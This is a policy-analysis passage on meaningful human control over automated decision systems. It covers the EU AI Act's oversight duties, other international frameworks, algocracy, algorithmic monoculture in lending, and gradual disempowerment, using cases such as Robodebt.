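The laws discussed here would have done little for these users, since in most cases nobody had deceived them or paid for a particular answer. The Digital Fairness Act would let people switch off a chatbot's persistent prompts to keep talking, but the users who regretted a message had requested it. The remedy would have to come mostly from developers. Before drafting a message to someone's partner, an assistant could ask what the user wants the partner to understand. This would leave the judgement to the user, though some users would like it less, judging by the ratings.

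## Frameworks that require meaningful human control

The right to contest a decision helps only people who use it. Some laws and policies instead require organisations to keep people in control of their software, whether or not anyone complains. The best-known standard is meaningful human control, under which a system's behaviour must respond to human reasons and be traceable to responsible people. Campaigners first demanded it for weapons, which is partly why it concerns the people who build and operate a system more than the people the system makes decisions about.

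### From weapons to welfare

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to UN talks on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Supporters insisted on the word "meaningful" because a person can be present without controlling anything. For example, someone who only presses a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but has no information on which to base a judgment.

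The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 the members asked an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement in time for a review conference in late 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions don't bind states. Liu and Xu found in 2025 that international humanitarian law had not adopted meaningful human control and that no definition of it had universal support. The United States, for example, has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous.

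Civilian software can also leave a human present but powerless, like the border officers in Wagner's study. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observes that the discussion is no longer limited to the military. Civilian laws mostly use other terms, such as "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase a more definite meaning. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their actions. In this theory, a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons to do otherwise, and if that process is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and rescue a neighbour, yet be unable to act on it. Someone who settles an important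 matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result because they chose the method.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat software as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions from the theory. The first, tracking, requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The system must register the facts that matter and change its behaviour when those facts or reasons change. One can test this by asking what the system would have done if things had been different. In their example, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and got the answers right, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

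The tracing condition requires that somebody can answer for the result. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, explains that at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does. That person need not be in control at the moment of the decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but we trace responsibility back to the choice to drink before driving.

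Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated benefit debts from averaged income, is a useful test of both conditions. The relevant reason was that a government may recover money only from people it has overpaid, but the scheme also raised debts against people whose earnings merely varied over the year. The average was close to actual fortnightly earnings for people with steady incomes, so the software was often right even though it did not check those earnings. To satisfy the tracking condition, the department could have obtained earnings records for each fortnight before raising a debt.

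Tracing gives a less clear result. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. So people in the chain arguably understood the problem, and an inquiry could trace the debts back to their decisions. That did little for claimants, who had to wait until 2023 for its findings. Tracing would have been useful mainly as a deterrent, if officials had expected to answer for the scheme personally.

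Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give duties to a system's users. Before relying on the system, users should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers should make that check feasible. If a caseworker finds during this check that they can't pause a debt while a claimant looks for old payslips, the system has a defect.

The two conditions can fail separately. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes imaginary welfare systems presented to its participants. In one, a few overworked officers approve most of the software's decisions without meaningful review, and claimants face substantial barriers to challenging mistakes. This system fails tracking whenever the software lacks a relevant fact that the claimant has, although responsibility may be easy to trace to whoever cut the staff. In another, even the welfare administration doesn't know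 how the software reaches its decisions, so nobody could show that it responds to the right reasons, and nobody understands it well enough to satisfy tracing. One might still hold the official who bought it responsible, as with the person who tossed the coin.

The theory requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials and judges long believed that the law required full repayment over small mistakes. Software that enforced this rule exactly would have responded to the legislature's reasons as officials and judges understood them, and people who understood the software would have been responsible, but the parents would have had no more influence than before.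 The parents' circumstances were arguably relevant moral reasons too, but the theory doesn't settle which reasons count. It protects the agency of the public and the deployer, but it protects the agency of affected people only where the rules already give weight to what they say.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept has stayed vague and contested in law. The AI Act avoids some of that vagueness by setting specific duties for "high-risk" systems. One group of these consists of AI that is, or helps to keep safe, a product for which EU law requires an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The other is a list of uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. Apart from employment, the list covers:

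- remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation by sensitive traits and emotion recognition;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply;
- admission to education, assessment of students and monitoring of exams;
- eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency calls;
- certain police uses, such as assessing evidence or the risk of reoffending;
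- risk assessments of travellers and the examination of visa and asylum applications;
- assistance to judges, and systems meant to influence how people vote.

The list leaves out content moderation and car insurance, so it wouldn't cover the insurer that sets premiums from drivers' social media posts. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page also exclude software that decides whether a health insurer must pay a claim, because this is neither risk assessment nor pricing. A refused claim may matter more to a patient than the price of the policy.

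The list expressly covers systems that reclaim benefits, but Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it because it was a fixed rule rather than AI. The Dutch risk model would have been covered because it learned from past cases. One of the Commission's examples is software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. It is high-risk even though a caseworker investigates every flag, because flagging can delay or suspend a payment.

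A listed system can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides for itself whether the exemption applies. According to the text of Article 6 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must document that decision and register the system, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026.

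In one of the Commission's examples, software summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But an office would buy such software mainly to save its staff from reading the reports. The software saves little time if they still read them, and if they don't, the summary may determine the decision and the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

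The Commission also places software that handles complaints after a loan refusal outside the category, provided it doesn't reassess the person's creditworthiness. The Act could therefore require strict oversight of a bank's credit score but none of the program that sorts refused applicants' letters. For the car-loan applicant who scored 190, the sorting program may matter more, because it could determine whether anyone reads about the hospital stay.

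### When the duties start

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

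Many systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the Act applies to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. The amendment's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a bank could buy credit-scoring software in 2029 without any of these duties if the vendor had launched it in November 2027 and had not changed its design. On the wording of the rule, the bank wouldn't owe refused applicants an explanation under Article 86 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the exemption is less serious for benefit claimants than for borrowers.

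There is a good argument for exempting old systems, since a provider can't easily redesign software that thousands of customers already use. But the exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs in place. It is also unclear whether refitting a model to newer data would count as a significant change. If it did, a lender might keep an outdated score to avoid the new duties that would come with a better one.

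### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is software that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and makes a recommendation to a caseworker.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, first requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build measures into the software, such as a screen that shows a claimant's earnings records beside the recommendation. It can also specify measures for the benefits office to take, such as a second check on every refusal.

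The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, including understanding its capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker should know that the software handles irregular earnings poorly, and a supervisor should be able to notice if refusals double in a week.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this duty with an on-screen warning, although there is limited evidence that general warnings work. Hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded their own view has better support, but the article doesn't require it.

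They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software displays 0.7 beside a claim, the caseworker needs to know whether this is the probability that the claimant is ineligible or a ranking against other claimants.

The most important ability for a claimant is the fourth, to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An override button alone may not be enough. If a caseworker can accept a refusal with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's approval to reverse it, most will accept. The provider could argue that it has enabled overriding, and a regulator would have to decide whether oversight on those terms is "effective".

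Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For a factory robot, a safe state usually means standing still. When benefits software halts, payments could either continue or all stop, and only the first is safe for somebody who needs the money for rent. The article doesn't settle this, so the office should decide it before the software goes live.

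An additional rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these settings, though an officer with seconds to stop a suspect may not have a colleague available to check the match.

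Article 14 gives all five abilities to the overseer, and the provider must enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require anyone to use them. Its wording allows a process in which a caseworker could override the software but never does, or one in which no claimant ever speaks to a caseworker.

How regulators test compliance therefore matters a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, a regulator would confirm that the benefits software has an override button and a manual. In an experiment, the regulator would mix wrong recommendations in with right ones and count how many of each the caseworkers reversed. Only the experiment could detect reviewers who make decisions worse, but a small provider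 may not be able to afford it. A reasonable compromise would be to use checklists for ordinary systems and experiments for those that can cut off someone's income.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

Article 26 regulates the organisation that uses the system, in this case the benefits office. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This comes closer than Article 14 to requiring a capable reviewer. But the office remains free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no limit on cases per person. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with 400 files a day lacks the necessary support. The 2026 amendment may help, because it requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26.

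The same amendment weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The amendment did not change Articles 14 and 26, so the people assigned to oversight must still be competent.

To the extent that the office controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Yearly income totals might well fail this test for a benefit that depends on fortnightly earnings. The office must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. Under such a rule, a run of tribunal decisions against Robodebt's method would have been a strong reason to stop. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the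 internal governance rules of financial services law.

The office must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs could show how often caseworkers departed from the recommendations, but six months is short for benefits cases. Robodebt claimants received debts for periods more than five years in the past, and an office that kept its logs only for the minimum period would by then have deleted the evidence of how its software handled their cases.

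A public authority may not use a listed system if the provider was required to register it in an EU database and failed to do so. Deployers that use listed systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must also tell those people that they are doing so. This notice, which doesn't invite a reply, is the only duty in the article that an ordinary claimant would see.

### Treaties, principles and policies

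Other frameworks divide the work between person and organisation differently. The table compares six of them with the AI Act.

| Framework | Binding? | Whose agency it mainly protects | What must happen | Remedy for the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Yes | The reviewer's | Systems allow oversight, and deployers assign competent people to it | Complaint to a regulator; an explanation under Article 86 |
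| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | On states that ratify it, once five have done so | The affected person's and the public's | States ensure oversight, transparency and procedural safeguards | Whatever national law provides to meet the treaty |
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | No | Everyone's, in general terms | Safeguards such as capacity for human agency and oversight; people can override harmful systems | None |
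| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No | The affected person's and the public's | Responsibility always rests with people or legal bodies | None, though it recommends a chance to put one's case to staff |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (US, 2022) | No | The affected person's | People can opt out where appropriate and reach a human | None |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada, 2019, revised 2023 and 2025) | On federal departments | The official's and the affected person's | A human takes the final decision where the impact is high | An explanation, and information on existing appeals |
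| AI Basic Act (South Korea, in force January 2026) | Yes | The overseer's, with an explanation for the affected person | Companies provide human supervision of "high-impact" AI | Mostly through the government; separate rights in data protection law |

The Council of Europe's treaty is the broadest of these. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. States must then make sure that people whose human rights are significantly affected by a system have enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. Each state may choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", so the treaty would give a loan applicant less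 certainty than a benefit claimant.

Under UNESCO's recommendation, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, states should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to people or existing legal bodies, which is very like the tracing condition. It also recommends that people be able to make submissions to a member of staff who can review and correct a decision. This is almost exactly what the car-loan applicant wants, but they couldn't sue the bank for failing to provide it. The OECD's principles are less specific. Their 2024 revision replaced "capacity for human determination" with "capacity for human agency and oversight", without defining agency.

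The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was a White House paper with an explicit disclaimer that it was not government policy. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly deal with problems. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned parts of the Blueprint into instructions for government agencies, including an opt-out in some cases. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and the White House website no longer carried the Blueprint. That April, OMB replaced its instructions with new ones that dropped the opt-out but still tell agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. The Blueprint therefore had some lasting effect on government agencies, but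 none on banks.

Canada's directive is narrower and more practical. A federal department must fill in a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels, and must publish the result. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones, where effects are hard to reverse or permanent. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules, so it would cover a Canadian system like Robodebt. It doesn't cover provinces or private companies. Departments answer the questionnaire themselves, although publication lets outsiders check the answers.

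South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide high-impact AI, which includes loan screening and decisions on public services, must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. People have a firmer claim under the country's data protection law, which since March 2024 has let them refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of them, with exceptions similar to those in Article 22 of the GDPR.

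### Who can enforce the duties

Suppose a European benefits office assigns an untrained temporary worker to oversee its software, and a claimant loses their income because of a mistake that a trained person would have caught. The office has broken Article 26. The claimant can complain to the regulator, which can investigate and in principle fine the office up to €15 million. But each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, and the Act does not require the regulator to correct the claimant's case.

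Compensation is also uncertain. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a breach of such duties had led to the harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. The claimant can still appeal against the benefit decision under national law and cite the worker's lack of training. A refused borrower usually has no comparable appeal.

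Article 86 of the AI Act entitles the claimant only to an explanation. Their rights under EU law to give their view and contest the decision come from Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not apply when a trained caseworker with real authority decides. Full compliance with Article 26 of the AI Act can therefore remove these rights.

UNESCO's recommendation and the American Blueprint describe the affected person's position most fully, but they give that person no enforceable rights. The AI Act has penalties, but its oversight duties concern the reviewer rather than the affected person. Focusing on organisations has some justification, because duties on them, unlike individual rights, also protect people who never complain. A regulator with the power to suspend Robodebt could have stopped it for everyone, which the successful appeals did not do.

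A legislature could let an affected person have a decision made again whenever the deployer can't show that a competent person with the required authority oversaw it. The claimant would have to ask but wouldn't need to prove that the outcome was wrong, and the deployer would have a strong reason to keep its logs for longer than six months. Deployers would object that a minor lapse in training records might force them to reopen thousands of correct decisions. The rule could meet much of that objection by covering only lapses that affected the person's own case. It could also require payments to continue until the new decision.

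## Loss of agency by society as a whole

The public can lose its say over how institutions treat people in general even when every decision about a person is accurate, lawful and open to challenge. SCHUFA's new credit score, for example, gives no address points to someone who has lived at their address for under seven months. Someone who moves house can check the calculation and find it correct. But if most lenders, landlords and phone companies used the score, millions of people in Germany would have a reason not to move. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, since SCHUFA wanted to predict missed payments, each company wanted a reliable score, and parliament never had to vote on it.

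Individual rights of challenge do little to address society's loss of agency. A person can appeal their own score and a reviewer can override it, but the person can't use that appeal to argue that the whole country relies too heavily on the scoring, and the public can't bring a case of its own.

### Danaher's argument about algocracy

The standard argument that automation can harm the public as a whole comes from Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*. An algocracy is a system of government in which software collects and organises the information behind decisions, and so limits what the people involved can do. Danaher means the word neutrally and doesn't use it for machines seizing power. The argument has two premises:

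1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algocratic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate government.

Premise 1 depends on what makes government legitimate. Danaher thinks both results and procedure matter, so good results can't fully make up for shutting people out. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions would be fine if only procedure mattered. People also need more than a general idea of a system's purpose. When tax software picks out likely evaders, for example, citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail.

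Danaher gives three reasons for premise 2. Companies and governments keep many systems secret. People often can't tell why a program that learned its own rules from data produced a particular result. Each new program is built on older ones written by other teams, so even a person with full access would need a long time to understand the whole system.

Premise 2 is too general. SCHUFA's twelve criteria are public, and a customer can understand them far better than a bank manager's private judgement. The premise fits complex learned models better, and the Dutch data protection authority still sees no technique that explains the most complex ones well enough. Danaher also accepts that algocratic systems can catch more tax evaders and may be less prejudiced than officials, so the conclusion is that they have a drawback, which a government might reasonably accept.

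*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that software doesn't seem to have such duties. Even if that is true, the ministers and officials who choose to use the software still have them.

### Whether bureaucracies were already opaque

Few citizens in 1970 could have explained how their tax office chose whom to audit. Real Life's *Rule by Nobody* describes bureaucracies as tending towards "inscrutable unaccountability, much as algorithms do". If governments were legitimate despite this opacity, it is hard to see why using software would make them illegitimate.

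Danaher replies that people's dependence on experts is a compromise we should escape if we can. This doesn't answer the objection, because if the offices it replaced were just as opaque, automation has taken nothing from the public. Danaher's better reply is that software may worsen an existing problem by widening the gap between those who control the data and everyone else.

*The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), by the legal scholar Michael Livermore in The Regulatory Review, argues that liberal democracies depend on officials who argue with their superiors, delay orders they oppose and respond to the people in front of them. Livermore calls a state without this resistance an "algoarchy", and isolated workers clicking "approve" would not prevent it. Livermore discusses Albania, whose government announced that an AI system would choose the suppliers for public contracts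 worth more than a billion dollars a year. Corruption in Albanian procurement makes this one of the better cases for automation. But local officials also use contracts to build alliances that may challenge the governing coalition, and a system designed to stop favouritism might stop that too.

American visa policy shows how much a government can do with fewer staff when it uses AI. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a 2025 State Department policy under which an AI tool searched foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. According to news reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students no evidence and did not explain what part the tool had played. Reading the posts without the tool would have taken many more officials, some of whom might have objected.

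Still, officials don't always resist. In the Dutch childcare scandal, human officials and judges enforced ruinous repayments for years, and software only helped to choose the families. Keeping people in government has some value because they might resist, but the public can't count on them to do so.

### When every lender uses the same model

The public can also lose options through many private choices. In an "algorithmic monoculture", many organisations rely on the same model or very similar ones. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If their refusals are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same person is about one in ten million. If the lenders share a model and a pass mark, all ten refuse the same people.

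| Independent models among the ten lenders | Applicants whom all ten refuse |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 125 |
| 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 1 in 5 |

Every lender in the table refuses 20% of applicants in every row, so a regulator who inspected the lenders one at a time would notice no difference.

Real lenders fall between the two extremes. Their refusals are never fully independent, because lenders read similar files and all have good reason to refuse someone with no income. But they rarely decide on exactly the same basis. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that American lenders most commonly use two scores, FICO and VantageScore, and that the size and price of a loan depend mostly on the score, though lenders may consider other information.

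Mortgages are probably closer to the bottom of the table. Many American lenders run applications through the underwriting program of either Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two largest government-sponsored buyers of mortgages. Both companies also required a credit score of at least 620 in the years that *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) examines, which gave lenders across the country the same reason to turn down somebody with 619. This shows that lenders rely on the same tools and cut-offs, but not how many people were refused by every lender.

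Other research suggests that decision-makers who use the same tools tend to refuse the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found in tests on standard datasets that models trained on the same data more often failed the same individuals. The evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that, among people who applied for ten jobs, one vendor's software rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

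### Whether monoculture shuts more people out

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the worry is exaggerated. Lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. If ten lenders together have enough for 90 out of 100 applicants, ten people will go without a loan whether the lenders use one model or ten. The "1 in 5" in the table assumes that lenders keep to their pass marks and leave money unlent.

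This is a good objection where places are limited, as in university admissions. It is weaker for car loans, because a lender that expects to lose money on an applicant who scores 190 won't approve them just because it has money left over.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture reduces agency. A shared model can reward things that people are able to change, and it is easier to check for discrimination. Trying one organisation after another mostly helps those with the time and money to do it. These points are reasonable, but if every lender used the same model, the car-loan applicant who missed payments while in hospital could not look for a lender that treats old missed payments more leniently. They could only wait for their file to improve. Someone else may get the loan instead, so the total number of refusals could stay the same while refused people had less power to do anything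 about their refusal.

Each lender may have good reason to adopt a shared model, even if it leaves more reliable borrowers unable to get a loan from any lender that uses it. Suppose the shared model wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers, while two lenders' own models would each wrongly refuse 10%. Each lender does better with the shared model. But if their own models' mistakes are independent, only 1% of reliable borrowers would be refused by both lenders, compared with 5% under the shared model. Separate models would also give unreliable borrowers two chances to be wrongly approved, so borrowers have more to gain from variety than lenders do. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a stronger result for firms choosing among candidates, that a shared algorithm can be more accurate for each firm and still make the firms' choices worse overall.

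Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may stop everyone from learning. A lender never finds out whether it was wrong to refuse someone, but a competitor with a different model might lend to that person and find out. In their simulations, separate algorithms were better than one algorithm of equal quality at learning which candidates were best. A single algorithm that pooled all their information did about as well at this and made better choices while learning, though it is unclear whether competing firms could build one.

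### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions may need people less as software does more of their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why institutions serve people. People influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without them. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and it can't carry out a policy that too many of its own staff refuse to apply. It would have much less reason to respond to people's needs if its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits instead.

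On this account, society can lose agency without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to competitors that don't. Those competitors then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. In the milder version, people grow richer while the economy responds to them less and less. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and humanity could die out. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this, and that building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough.

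*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who were losing income and influence over many years would have time to vote, strike or pass laws. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these responses would weaken at the same time, which explains how resistance might fail but does not show that it must.

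Pensioners also fit the thesis poorly. Rich democracies spend heavily on them although most have stopped working, largely because they vote. One could reply that pensioners are a minority in a society that still depends on work. Oil states may be the closest test. Several oil-funded monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them few political rights, whereas Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore last at least some decades after a state stops needing its citizens' taxes.

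The thesis is about the future and hard to test now, but a long fall in the share of national income paid to workers would be a warning sign, even if the economy were growing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It treats risks to human autonomy as systemic risks, alongside effects on jobs, and cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept a machine's output too readily. It also finds that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companions show signs of greater loneliness. These effects on individuals could add up to a loss for society, since a public that examines claims less carefully is easier to govern badly, but the evidence doesn't measure the public's influence over institutions.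 The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

### Rules for whole systems

Public registers let journalists, unions and campaigners find out which systems exist. Britain has one for government tools, and the EU's AI Act provides for one that covers many high-risk systems. Agencies don't always disclose what they should, as Australia's regulator found. Even a complete register of government tools would not show that ten private lenders had bought the same score. A financial regulator would have to ask every lender which models it uses and publish the totals.

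Impact assessments have a similar limitation. Those that Canada requires of its federal departments can reveal a bad design before anyone uses the system. But a lender that assessed its own model would report that it refuses 20% of applicants without knowing whether the other nine lenders refuse the same people. An assessment would have to cover the whole market to identify applicants whom every lender refuses.

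Consultation gives the public a say in a system's aims if people can understand what they are discussing. Pamuk warns that technical disclosure mostly empowers experts, who often work for the companies that built the software. Pamuk proposes that officials instead defend the whole system in public by explaining its goal, how well it meets that goal and who gains or loses. For example, Germans don't need to understand the statistics behind SCHUFA's address rule to decide whether a credit score should count against people who move.

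The dispute over Britain's 2020 exam grades supports this view. The grading algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers in England had recommended, partly based on each school's past results. Pupils could easily see why that was unfair to a strong student at a weak school, and after protests the government dropped the algorithm within a week. In the same year, after campaign groups sued, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government records to look for likely fraud, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked. The public found out about both systems, so these cases are a poor guide to how often registers or consultation succeed.

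Bans don't depend on anyone noticing a particular decision, but organisations can get round them. San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other police forces to run searches for them. For lending, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate the whole sector, which would address monoculture directly. But if several companies trained their models on the same credit files, they could still refuse many of the same people, so a limit on market share would also need a test of how often the models agree.
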